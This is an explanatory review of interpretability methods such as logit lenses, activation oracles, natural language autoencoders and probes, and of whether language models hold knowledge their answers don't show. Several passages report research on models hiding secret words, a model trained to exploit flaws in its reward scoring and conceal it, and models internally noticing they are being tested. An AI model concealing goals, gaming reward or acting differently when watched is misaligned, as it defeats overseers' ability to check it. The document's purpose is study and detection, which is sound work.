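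The tuned lens is trained to estimate the model's final prediction, whether or not that prediction is true. If a model completes the knuckle sentence with "arthritis", training pushes the lens towards "arthritis" at every layer. This has an advantage over training a probe on correct answers, because it doesn't push the lens to learn facts that the model doesn't use. But when a middle layer and the last layer give different answers, the lens can't show which is right. The middle layer may hold an answer that later layers override, or it may not have finished the calculation. To find out, a tester needs questions with known answers.

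### When a middle layer beats the last

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, tested models on 14 text-classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive. Each prompt contained up to 40 solved examples. In one version of the prompts the labels were correct, and in the other each class was consistently given another class's label. The researchers decoded every layer with the logit lens.

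In GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, the two versions gave similar accuracy until about layer 13 or 14 and then diverged. Switching off parts of the network after layer 16 showed which parts were responsible:

| Switched off after layer 16 | Accuracy, wrong labels | Accuracy, correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Attention and MLPs | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Attention only | 47.6% | 64.5% |
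| MLPs only | 38.0% | 65.8% |

Attention in the late layers caused almost all the damage, and some of it copied wrong labels from the examples. Removing five attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, closed 38.9% of the gap between the two versions on average. In Llama2-7B, layer 19 beat the full model on all 14 tasks. The effect also appeared in instruction-tuned models, but it was much smaller in some other models. In GPT-NeoX, removing the late layers raised accuracy only from 45.2% to 46.1%, which is within the margin of error.

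Halawi and colleagues suspected that a model in this situation represents the right answer but outputs the wrong one in imitation of the examples. The results fit that idea, but after 40 mislabelled examples the wrong label is the better prediction of what comes next, so they also fit the simpler idea that layer 16 has not yet fully taken the pattern into account. The false examples do affect layer 16, whose accuracy is 16 points lower with wrong labels than with correct ones. Layer 16 is the better place to read only when the prompt is misleading, which a tester may not know in advance.

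*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tests Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on letter counting, without misleading examples. The models were asked how many times a letter appears in a word, and the correct answer was equally often 1, 2 or 3. The base models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma mostly answered "1" whatever the word. Yet probes trained on the hidden states at the end of the word recovered the right count more than 80% of the time in most layers.

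They then used the logit lens to find where in the model the gap widens between the probability of the model's answer and that of the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last layer's MLP widened the gap by about 4 points, the last layer's attention by 9 and its MLP by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP accounted for nearly all the widening, about 7.5 points. Larger and instruction-tuned models showed a similar pattern.

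Datta and colleagues conclude that late layers suppress an answer the model has already computed. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the figures. They measured the gap only on wrong answers, where it has to be positive by the last layer. The gap would also widen if the late layers only strengthened an existing preference. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes did clearly worse at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer, than at the end of the word, so some of the information about the count may never reach the end of the prompt.

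### Early guesses

An early decoding is often not an answer but a common word, which is the best available guess when there is little context to go on. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to four base models as they continued Wikipedia text. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens in English, such as "the", compared with 33% of the final predictions. About 80% of those early predictions had changed by the last layer.

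Multiple-choice questions show a similar pattern. The valid options rise to the top of the ranking in the first half of the network, and the second half determines which of them ranks first. On MMLU, Pythia-6.9B leaned towards A in the middle layers and kept switching its top choice in the later ones. On a sentiment task, it favoured "positive" until the last layer. A tester who reads a middle layer could therefore mistake a default answer for the model's belief.

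Gupta and colleagues checked the two stages without the lens. They took the hidden state from a sentiment question and inserted it while the model was answering an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter when they inserted it in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it in a late layer.

Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, found a sharper transition on factual questions. For each answer, such as "Argentina", Rana averaged the hidden states of all the questions to which a model gave that answer, then matched each new question's hidden state to the nearest average. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, this method identified the model's answer 32% of the time at layer 14 and 71% at layer 15. In the other three models, the jump came between 62% and 71% of the way through their layers.

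The hidden states matched the answer the model gave, even when it was wrong. When the model answered a question wrongly, shifting its hidden state in late layers from the average state for the wrong answer to the average for the right one corrected the reply 83–97% of the time. Random shifts of the same size corrected it 2–4% of the time. Before the jump, shifts toward the right answer almost never worked.

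Rana also looked at near misses, where a model answers an open question wrongly but picks the right option when shown a list. At the layer of the jump, the right answer's average was often already among the nearest. For Llama-3.1-8B, this distinguished near misses from other errors with an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.82 for ranking the right answer by its output probability. The two methods also gave close results in the other three models, so the signal in the middle layer was still present in the output.

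### Contrasting late layers with early ones

If early layers hold generic guesses and later layers add facts, choosing words by the change between them might be more accurate than using the final prediction. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), short for "decoding by contrasting layers", uses this idea and illustrates it with the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" is probable at every depth because it is a plausible kind of word, while "Olympia", the right answer, becomes more probable in the higher layers.

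At each token, DoLa decodes a set of candidate layers with the logit lens and picks the layer $M$ whose distribution differs most from the final one. It then scores each token $x$ by how much its probability has grown:

$$\text{score}(x) = \log P_L(x) - \log P_M(x)$$

Suppose the final layer gives "Seattle" .40 and "Olympia" .30, and the earlier layer gives them .40 and .05. "Olympia" has become six times as probable and "Seattle" hasn't changed, so DoLa picks "Olympia". DoLa also excludes any token whose final probability is less than a tenth of the top token's. Otherwise, it would pick a nonsense word whose probability rose from one in a million to one in a thousand. The calculation resembles PMI scoring, but it compares against an earlier layer instead of a prompt without the question.

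On TruthfulQA, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both true and informative by 12 to 17 points in four LLaMA models. Much of the gain came from answering more often. With DoLa, LLaMA-33B declined to answer 8.2% of the time, down from 38.1%. Its share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 31.7% to 49.1%, but its share of true answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, because the test counts declining to answer as true.

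The method depends on the early layer giving a meaningful distribution, and in a newer model it mostly doesn't. In *PruneCD*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The early distributions that DoLa used had an average entropy of 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the full model. Llama 3.1's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a uniform distribution would have an entropy of 11.76. On average, the early layer's top 25 tokens included only 0.43 of the full model's top 25.

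Subtracting a nearly uniform distribution takes about the same amount from every token's score, so the ranking barely changes. This fits the results on TriviaQA, where accuracy was 67.0% with greedy decoding and 67.3% with DoLa. But on TruthfulQA, the share of true answers fell from 88.9% to 79.1% with DoLa, while the share of informative answers rose from 42.0% to 66.5%. Some of this difference may come from DoLa's penalty on repeated words or from a different choice of layers for that test.

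Yu and colleagues propose comparing the full model with a copy that skips a few selected layers but still runs the last ones. This contrast was much more informative, with an entropy of 2.27 and 15.5 shared tokens. It raised the share of true answers on TruthfulQA to 92.8%, but it raised accuracy on TriviaQA only to 67.5%, recovering few facts that the final layer had missed.

### Activation oracles

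The lenses can only return single tokens. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's hidden states as input and answers questions about them in sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by fine-tuning a copy of the model they want to read. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question such as "Is this statement true?". Early in the oracle's own calculation, a program adds the other model's hidden state $v$ to the oracle's hidden state $h$ at each placeholder:

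$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The second term keeps the direction of $v$ but rescales it to the length of $h$, so the oracle always receives inputs of a familiar size.

The oracle's training set has about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model), answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the hidden states it receives. Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracle on models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. It identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading the model's internals. When the secret was an encoded instruction, the oracle succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 52%. But on one of the three kinds of secret they tested, a simple method that needed no access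 to the model's internals did better than the oracle.

An oracle's failure to mention something is weak evidence that it isn't there. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training an oracle on a particular secret-keeping model made it worse at reading that model, contrary to their expectation. For models trained only on the secret-word game, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret. A probe could still find the word inside the oracle, so the oracle had received the information but had learned not to report it.

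An oracle's answer also doesn't show whether it is a guess. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways of measuring confidence on four oracles, which named the secret word correctly on 17% to 65% of samples. Asking an oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 gave no useful signal. In one pair of examples, an oracle reported 100% for both a right answer and a wrong one. Agreement among 20 sampled answers was more informative, at 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

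Scoring each of the 20 possible words directly worked best, and it also raised accuracy, in one case to more than double. In free text, generic words such as "secret" took probability from the right word, just as synonyms do when a tester scores offered answers. Accuracy also depended on the layer. An oracle for Qwen3.6-27B was right 6% of the time with hidden states from halfway through the model and 41% of the time with states from three-quarters of the way through. An oracle is itself a language model, so all the earlier questions about readouts apply to its answers too.

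### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle needs training questions with known answers, and the tester has to know what to ask. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs neither. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model together. The verbaliser turns a hidden state $h$ into a short English text, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the hidden state from that text alone. Both start by learning from summaries of the preceding text written by Claude Opus 4.5. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for texts that give a better reconstruction $\hat{h}$, which they measure as

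$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state. The score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. It was 0.3–0.4 after the summaries and 0.6–0.8 at the end of training.

The explanations can reveal things the model hasn't written. After Claude Opus 4.6 had read the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", the explanation already mentioned "rabbit", the rhyme the model would use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit-related words in the explanation to mouse-related ones, converted both versions back into hidden states, and added the difference to the model's hidden states. In about half the attempts, the model then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house". This shows that the explanation contained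 information the model used.

The researchers also looked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. The explanations mentioned this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model's own text never mentioned it. The rate in ordinary coding sessions was 4%, which came from two sessions, both about designing evaluations. On the evaluations, the rate rose or fell as expected when the researchers strengthened or weakened the model's internal representation of being tested, and it stayed the same or fell when they made the prompts more realistic. But on a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer, the explanations mentioned being tested less often than the model's own text did, so the rates are useful only for comparing conditions.

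The explanations also contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation mentioned a particular book of royal records that the text never named. General themes were more reliable than specifics, and so were claims that recurred over several tokens.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true explanation. Suppose the verbaliser always wrote "Rome" for Paris and "Paris" for Rome. A reconstructor that had learned the same code would rebuild the hidden states perfectly, but the explanations would mislead human readers. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves a general version of this argument, then measures how much a reader can learn from the explanations. A language model was given an explanation and had to pick out the true account of a conversation from versions with one or two details changed. On a scale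 where 0 is the score with a mismatched explanation and 100% is perfect, it scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. With the conversation itself, it scored 92–100%. With an activation oracle's answer instead of the explanation, it scored 19%, and with the logit lens, it scored at most 7%.

### What the reader adds

Both kinds of reader are language models with their own knowledge. A hidden state contains traces of the nearby text, so a reader could rebuild that text and answer from it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes this problem, known as text inversion, as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate. Suppose a reader receives a hidden state from the prompt about cracking knuckles and writes that the habit is harmless. It may have found that fact in the hidden state, or it may have recognised the topic and supplied the fact itself.

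The best check is to test an oracle on facts that weren't in its training data. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented biographies that the oracle had never seen, then gave it hidden states from a prompt that contained only a person's name. The oracle gave the correct detail, such as a favourite food or sport, about 14% of the time for the open-weight models, compared with 5% for an untrained copy. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was correct 35% of the time. So oracles can read stored facts from hidden states, but they usually fail.

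Secret words provide a similar test. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalisers to twelve models with secrets that the verbalisers had not seen in training. The explanations named the secret word at 14–27% of token positions. But these models give hints, so a verbaliser could reconstruct the hints and guess a secret word such as "moon" from them. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues avoided this problem by subtracting the original model's hidden state on the same prompt and verbalising the difference. They recovered the word for most of the models, and the most informative positions came before the user's message, where there were no hints to reconstruct.

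Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audit of a deliberately misaligned version of Haiku 3.5 lacks this safeguard. The model's developers had trained it on documents about a made-up Oxford study of flaws in the systems that score a model's replies during training, and had taught it to exploit those flaws and hide this. NLA explanations sometimes named the study, and they helped an AI agent discover the hidden motive without access to the training data. However, the verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its own weights also contained information about the study. An explanation that names the study is therefore good evidence that the model's training covered it, but weaker evidence that the model was using that knowledge at the token in question.

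Methods that decode hidden layers into words do worst on facts about the model's own processing that its text doesn't reveal, which is where they would be most useful. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then ran them again without the hint to see whether it had changed the answer. A probe could detect from the hidden state whether the hint had caused the answer, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint. When a monitor could no longer use knowledge of the right answers as a shortcut, it could recover little about the hint's effect from the explanations, the oracle's answers or the logit lens.

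## Trained probes, and what they add to the output probabilities

A probe turns a hidden state into one number, usually an estimate of the chance that an answer is right, whereas activation oracles and natural language autoencoders turn it into sentences. Many claims that models have more knowledge than their answers show are based on probes. To judge such a claim, readers need to know how the researchers trained the probe and how much of the same information was already in the output probabilities.

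### How to train and test a probe

To train a probe for correctness, a researcher collects questions with answers and labels each answer right or wrong. The model processes each pair, and the researcher saves the hidden state $h$ at one layer and one token position. Logistic regression then looks for a vector $w$ and a constant $b$ that make this probability high for right answers and low for wrong ones:

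$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The language model's weights stay fixed. The vector $w$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score rises as a hidden state moves along it. When the labels are "true" and "false", researchers often call $w$ a truth direction.

The researcher then uses the probe to score new examples. The usual measure is AUC, the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scores higher, with ties counting half. Suppose a probe gives two right answers 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers 0.7 and 0.2. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Accuracy depends on the cut-off. It is 75% with a cut-off of 0.5 but 50% with a cut-off of 0.1, where the probe accepts all four answers. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no cut-off and doesn't change when the same amount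 is added to every score.

How well a probe detects errors depends on which tokens it reads. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) detected errors better than earlier methods by reading the hidden states at the exact tokens of the answer rather than elsewhere in the reply.

The choice of training examples also affects what a probe learns. If the researcher makes up the wrong answers, the probe may only learn to identify answers to which the model assigns low probability. If the examples are the model's own replies, most right answers come from questions the model can usually answer and most wrong ones from questions it usually can't, so the probe may learn to distinguish the two kinds of question. Gekhman and colleagues tried to avoid both problems in *Inside-Out*. They trained on questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding,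 and paired each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the model at a high temperature for the same question.

Even a high AUC doesn't show that the model's later layers use the information the probe detects. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) adds that a model may use information even when a probe fails to detect it, since the information may be stored in a form the probe can't read.

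A probe can even succeed without reading anything specific to the model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. On the full test sets, probes mostly did about as well with a different model's hidden states as with the model's own. Gemma's hidden states, for instance, helped predict errors by Qwen and Llama. The probes were probably detecting, in large part, that some questions are hard for every model. When the researchers kept only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics.

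### Ranking answers with a probe

The ranking measure of knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues use works with a probe's scores as well as with output probabilities. For a question $q$ and a scoring rule $S$, with $a$ standing for a right answer and $w$ for a wrong one, it is

$$K_q(S) = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(q, a) > S(q, w)}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

External rules use only the model's output probabilities, while internal rules may use its hidden states. In their terms, a model has hidden knowledge if some internal rule gives a higher average $K$ than every external rule.

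In one example, they ask Gemma-2-9B which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Answer | Probability of the answer | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | .980 | .465 |
| Volvo (right) | .012 | .926 | .080 |
| BMW Group | .001 | .980 | .065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | .245 | .028 |
| BMW | .761 | .941 | .024 |
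| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | .002 |
| $K$ | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones. It also gives every answer a score below .5, so a cut-off of .5 would reject them all. This doesn't affect $K$, which depends only on the order of the scores.

$K$ is close to AUC, but researchers usually calculate AUC over all questions together. Suppose one question has three right candidates and one wrong one, and another has one right and three wrong. A rule that scores every answer to the first question .9 and every answer to the second .1 has an AUC of 0.75, because it gives the easier question higher scores. Its $K$ is 0 on both questions, since it never scores a right answer above a wrong answer to the same question. A high $K$ is therefore better evidence than a high AUC that a model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

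The full study used about 1,700 questions, each asking for a person's spouse, a product's maker, a musician's record label or a book's author. Instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B each generated 1,000 sampled answers per question, and another language model marked them. Gekhman and colleagues added the reference answer when it wasn't among the samples, which happened on 64% of questions. They compared the probe with three external rules: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True).

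The probe had the highest average $K$ in all 12 combinations of model and question type. On average, its $K$ was 40% higher than that of the best external rule, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These gaps are relative, so a rise in $K$ from .50 to .70 counts as 40%. P(True) was the best external rule every time, and without it Llama's gap would have been considerably larger. Asking the model to judge an answer and reading the probabilities therefore reveals some of what seems hidden when looking only at its written answers.

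For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 samples. The figure fell to 7.2% under a stricter count, which also required that no sample was right in any wording and that the reference answer had a probability below 1%. Sampling was bound to miss some improbable answers, but it is surprising that the model's hidden states seem to favour an answer to which the model assigns such a low probability.

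This knowledge is hard to use, because a probe can only choose from the answers on the list. Picking the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised average accuracy to 23.7%, from 21.2% with greedy decoding. With the reference answer added to the list, accuracy would have been 32.0%, but a real user wouldn't have the reference answer.

### A model that answered YES 1,200 times

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied a gap that looks even larger. They gave Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO. They wrote 600 sets of premises, covering 30 logical structures in 20 topics each. Each set appeared once with a valid conclusion and once with that conclusion made invalid by a single edit, usually by switching a statement between positive and negative. The model answered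 YES to all 1,200 items, so its accuracy was 50%.

They then looked at the margin, the difference between the scores of the two answer tokens:

$$m = z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}}$$

If only these two answers are allowed, the model answers YES whenever the margin is above 0. Suppose the margins are close to 6 for true conclusions and close to 4 for false ones. The model then always answers YES, because every margin is above 0. But every true conclusion has a higher margin than every false one, so the margin has an AUC of 1, and moving the cut-off from 0 to 5 would classify every item correctly.

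The threshold offset measures how many standard deviations the average margin is from the point where the answer flips. In the invented example, the average is 5 and the standard deviation is about 1, so the offset is about 5. For Qwen3-0.6B it was 4.6. The model's margins for true and false conclusions overlapped, but their AUC was still 0.887. A probe on the hidden states reached 0.964 on logical structures that were not in its training data.

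Villuri and colleagues fitted a new cut-off on 29 structures, tested it on the thirtieth, and repeated this for every structure. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. A tester who has no labels but knows that half of the conclusions are valid can instead use the median margin as the cut-off, which also gave 81.0%.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. It reduced the offset from 4.6 to about 0 and raised accuracy to 81.9%, while the margin's AUC only rose from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples seem to have mostly moved the cut-off and had little effect on how well the model judged the logic. The same was true of other changes to the prompt. Across 90 combinations of model, wording, answer words and option order, accuracy fell as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93).

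The larger Qwen3 models had little or no offset:

| Measurement | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer, accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Margin with fitted cut-off, accuracy | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin, AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe, AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage in AUC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's for a different reason, which was that it didn't always follow the answer format. It wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of the 1,200 replies, but its margins ranked the conclusions just as well.

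The probe's advantage at 8B is only 0.008, partly because the margin already ordered nearly all true–false pairs correctly. The margin misordered about 2.0% of the pairs, and the probe about 1.1%. That is a sizeable reduction in errors, but it would rarely change what a tester concludes about the model.

### Three diagnoses

When a model's answers are no better than guessing, Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe together to find out why.

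| Diagnosis | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What could recover the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | Moving the cut-off, or a prompt that moves it |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | A method with access to the hidden states |
| Absent | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Nothing that reads the model at this point |

On the logic items, Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated, and the probe's extra 0.076 suggests a small amount of concealment.

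They also tested the model on a maze task. The prompt listed an ant's moves on a grid and a proposed final position, and the model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, which fits the third diagnosis. On paths of two or three moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704. So the probe added the most, 0.118, on a task the model could only partly do. The small gap at 8B on the logic items may not hold for harder tasks.

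"Absent" here means only that a linear probe found little at the layers and tokens the researchers tested. The model could still hold the answer in a more complicated form, or work it out if it were allowed to write.

The three diagnoses don't cover an AUC far below 0.5. Villuri and colleagues found one when they replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, so that B meant the conclusion was supported and A meant it wasn't. In one option order, Qwen3-4B's margin had an AUC of 0.03, so the ranking was almost perfectly backwards. The model apparently distinguished valid from invalid conclusions but attached the verdicts to the wrong letters. Moving the cut-off left accuracy at about 50%, because a new cut-off doesn't reverse the ranking. Reversing it would have given an AUC of 0.97, but a tester would need items with known answers to discover that.

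### Clues in the text

A probe can also score well by picking up clues unrelated to the judgment it is supposed to read. On the logic items, Villuri and colleagues removed the premises and trained a probe on the model's hidden states for the conclusion alone. Without premises, nothing in the input determines whether a conclusion follows, yet the probe had an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the right premises were included. Many of the edited conclusions were probably less plausible sentences, which the probe could have picked up.

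When the edit negated the conclusion, the probe without premises had an AUC of 0.933. When the edit swapped the roles of two things in the sentence and kept the same words, that probe fell to 0.592, while the probe with premises reached 0.915. The gap between the two probes on role swaps is much better evidence that the model had used the premises. In the maze task, the position alone can't show whether an answer is true, because every false position is the true endpoint of another path. A probe that saw only the position scored exactly 0.500.

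Written answers have more of these clues. Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusions themselves and then trained probes to predict which ones were right. For comparison, they trained a classifier on ten visible features of the answer, such as length, format and completeness. With careful labels from two other language models, this classifier had an AUC of 0.947 for the 4B model, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot without looking inside the network.

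Labelling answers by keyword match made the probes look better. It counted 15.7% of answers as correct, compared with 5.5% under the stricter labels. The keyword labels partly depended on an answer's wording, so a probe could predict them from the wording. Even with these labels, the visible features slightly beat the probe, at 0.870 against 0.856. Hidden states may still contain something useful about written answers, but a study can't show this without comparing probes with visible features.

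### Whether the two results conflict

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already present in the output scores. This is well supported for their own logic items, but a threshold offset can't explain the 40% gap that Gekhman and colleagues found. $K$ compares answers to the same question, so shifting all their scores by a constant doesn't change their ranking. If the margins for "Volvo" and "BMW" are 6 and 4, subtracting 5 gives 1 and −1, and "Volvo" still comes first. An offset can explain how a model with a margin AUC of 0.887 scored 50%, but not why a probe ranks answers better than the output does.

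The 40% gap should therefore be compared with the probe's advantages over the margin, which were 0.076 at 0.6B and 0.008 at 8B. Gekhman and colleagues found larger gaps in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, though on a different scale. Differences between the tasks could explain much of this. The logic items supplied all the necessary information in the prompt, and the larger models were close to perfect. The factual questions required models to recall obscure facts and had many plausible wrong answers. Villuri and colleagues used synthetic problems in English and models of at most 8 billion parameters, so their results provide little evidence about how models recall obscure facts.

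The probe's training may also have contributed to the 40% gap. The probe learned from 2,000 labelled questions of the same four types as the test questions, while the external rules were not trained. Gekhman and colleagues kept the facts in the two sets separate, but the probe could still have learned what right answers to such questions usually look like. All the right answers in its training set matched the dataset's reference answer exactly, and the wrong ones came from sampling at a temperature of 2. The probe may therefore have learned to score names in the dataset's standard form higher, which would favour the reference answers that the researchers added to the lists.

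A preference for probable answers can't explain the 9% of cases. The right answers in the training set were the ones the model wrote with greedy decoding, so a probe that had only learned to favour probable strings would have given one of its lowest scores to an answer the model never wrote. Training a classifier on only the text of the answers would show how much their form contributes.

Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that comparing a probe with a model's output favours the probe when only the probe gets labelled examples. They found that probes were more accurate than GPT2-XL's output on three sets of questions, but noted that the probes had learned from many examples and the model had been given none. After they fine-tuned the model on the right answers, its output was more accurate than the probe by 6.9 points on science questions and 4.0 points on factual claims, but less accurate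 by 1.7 points on general yes-or-no questions. Fine-tuning changes the model, so the new output isn't a reading of the original one. Still, labelled examples can improve either readout.

### Comparing probes with better output scores

The size of a probe's advantage also depends on which output score it is compared with. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and MMLU. They used a very simple probe, the difference between the average hidden states of right and wrong answers to 50 labelled questions. It was less accurate than the best lettered scoring in all 36 combinations of model and test, by 3.4 to 26.0 points, but more accurate than cloze scoring in 34 of them. The probe therefore seems to reveal hidden knowledge in these models only when it is compared with cloze scoring.

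*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained a different kind of probe, which gives each option its own score, and found it consistently more accurate than the answers that Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote. A second set of probes, trained to predict which option the model would choose, was often over 90% accurate. The hidden states therefore contained information about both the right answer and the model's choice. But because the first probes score each option separately, they can also learn to cancel the model's preference for a letter, as PriDe does, so some of their advantage may not come from extra knowledge.

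A more direct test is to give a classifier everything available from the output, then measure how much the hidden states add. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) ran this test on two models answering cybersecurity questions in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. Their output-side classifier used the prompt, the answer's text and form, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated samples. On multiple-choice questions, adding the hidden states raised the AUC by 0.029 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.060 for Llama-3.1-8B. The gain for Llama fell to 0.039 when the classifier also had the full text of the reply.

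The other task was to recall the official identifier of an attack technique or software weakness. The hidden states alone predicted errors better here than on the multiple-choice questions, but they added only 0.002 to the output's AUC for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama. For Qwen, the identifier the model wrote was enough to predict errors with an AUC of 0.983, partly because the same identifiers could appear in the training and test data. Li, Ma and Wang therefore warn that a probe's own AUC doesn't show how much the probe would add to the output.

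Hidden states had their clearest advantage on TruthfulQA. In the tests by Armstrong and colleagues, the simple probe beat the output in 11 of 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. Many questions in this test have a popular but false answer, like the one about cracking knuckles, so the most probable answer is often wrong. A version of the probe that saw the answers without the questions kept 96% of the accuracy. It also separated true from false statements outside its training data, which suggests that it had learned more than the wording of this one test. The advantage disappeared for Qwen2.5-14B, whose output was already as good as the probe.

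### Three kinds of disagreement

An average can't show what happens on individual questions, where a probe and an output may each be right about different things. Liu and colleagues sorted these disagreements by how confident each readout was:

- In confabulation, the output is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- In deception, the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right.
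- In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some groups of questions and the output on others.

They use "deception" because earlier studies did, and they don't claim that the models intended to mislead anyone. A confident probe alongside a confident wrong answer is consistent with a model having the right answer and giving another, but doesn't prove that this happened.

They examined GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two older base models. Only CREAK, a set of true and false claims, produced many cases in the second category, but it also produced many in which the probe was wrong. On the other two sets, at least one readout had low confidence in most disagreements. On general yes-or-no questions, the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse.

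Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration. Answers to which the probe gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time, while the output was often overconfident. A weighted average of the two probabilities, with weights chosen on separate questions, beat the probe alone in four of six cases, so each readout must have contained information that the other lacked. For GPT-J on science questions, accuracy was 84.1% for the output, 88.6% for the probe and 90.5% for the combination.

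A threshold offset may explain part of the CREAK result. GPT-J's output was right on 50.4% of the claims and the probe on 71.0%, which resembles the pattern for Qwen3-0.6B before the repair. Accuracy alone can't show whether GPT-J's scores for "true" and "false" ranked the claims well but were split at a bad cut-off. Liu and colleagues used one prompt for each set of questions and thought a better one might change the CREAK results substantially.

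### Truth, recall and difficulty

If a probe has found a general representation of truth, it should work on kinds of statement that were not in its training data. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on simple claims such as "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were almost perfect on new claims of this kind but had an AUC near 0 on negated ones, so they had learned something that reverses when the sentence contains "not". Probes trained the same way on the middle layers worked on both kinds.

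Even in late layers, probes trained on simpler claims failed on harder ones. A probe trained to check whether two cities are in the same country had an AUC of only 0.57 on claims about how many of five cities are in a given country. A probe trained on the five-city claims reached 0.82, so the layers did contain the information, but along a different direction. Probes trained on sums with two operations had an AUC below 0.65 on sums with three. Instructions also changed the truth direction, which was almost at right angles to the original when the model was asked whether a simple factual claim was correct instead of only being shown the claim.

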